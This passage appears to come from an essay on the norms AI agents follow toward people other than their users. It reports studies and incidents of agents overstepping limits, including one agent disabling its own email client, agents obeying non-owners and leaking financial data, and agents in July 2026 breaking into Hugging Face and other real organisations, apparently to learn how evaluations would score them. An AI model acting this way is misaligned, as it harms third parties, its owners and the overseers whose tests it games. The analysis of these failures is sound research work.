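An agent that treats its user appropriately may still treat other people inappropriately. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and a shared chat service, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. Anyone else who interacted with it was a non-owner.

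The agents sometimes obeyed non-owners who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and shared libellous material with other agents. These cases involve different norms, since obeying a non-owner is a mistake about who may give instructions, while libel harms a third party who may never have spoken to the agent.

In one of the cases, an agent trying to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. The agent had recognised a norm of confidentiality and given it great weight, perhaps too much. It failed because it misjudged what its action would achieve, and its owner was left with an agent that couldn't use email.

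Shapira and colleagues encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents, so the eleven main cases show what can happen, not how often it does. They also report failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email and another in which an agent rejected an attempt to manipulate it. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, which is inconvenient in an assistant but limits side effects.

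Some agents in *ClawsBench* also sent internal financial data to people outside the company. Others removed the budget figures first but still sent the email to an outside address. These agents evidently recognized that budgets are sensitive, but did not account for who was allowed to receive the message.

None of these tests measures a cascade. The office test counts the unrequested invitations an agent sends to outside partners when it moves a meeting, but not the effects when those partners rearrange their own meetings. The coding test checks the files at the end of a single task. Neither would detect harm that adds up across many agents, as with the restaurant assistants. The evidence on language models is therefore mostly about first-round harms, which should be the easiest for common sense to prevent.

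### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI concluded that a large group of its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it later paused part of its training for two weeks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

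It is hard to believe that these agents didn't know breaking into a company's systems is wrong. If METR is right about their aim, the incident is mainly evidence about how much weight they gave that norm, since they put learning about their score ahead of the interests of a company outside the test. The setting may also have made the norm less clear, because some cybersecurity tests require agents to hack.

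Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The company concluded that the evaluations had been misconfigured. The breaches could reflect a failure of either weight or foresight. If the models recognised that the organisations were real and attacked them anyway, they gave the norm too little weight. But if they mistook the organisations for part of the exercise, they lacked foresight, and a stronger aversion to attacking outsiders wouldn't have helped.
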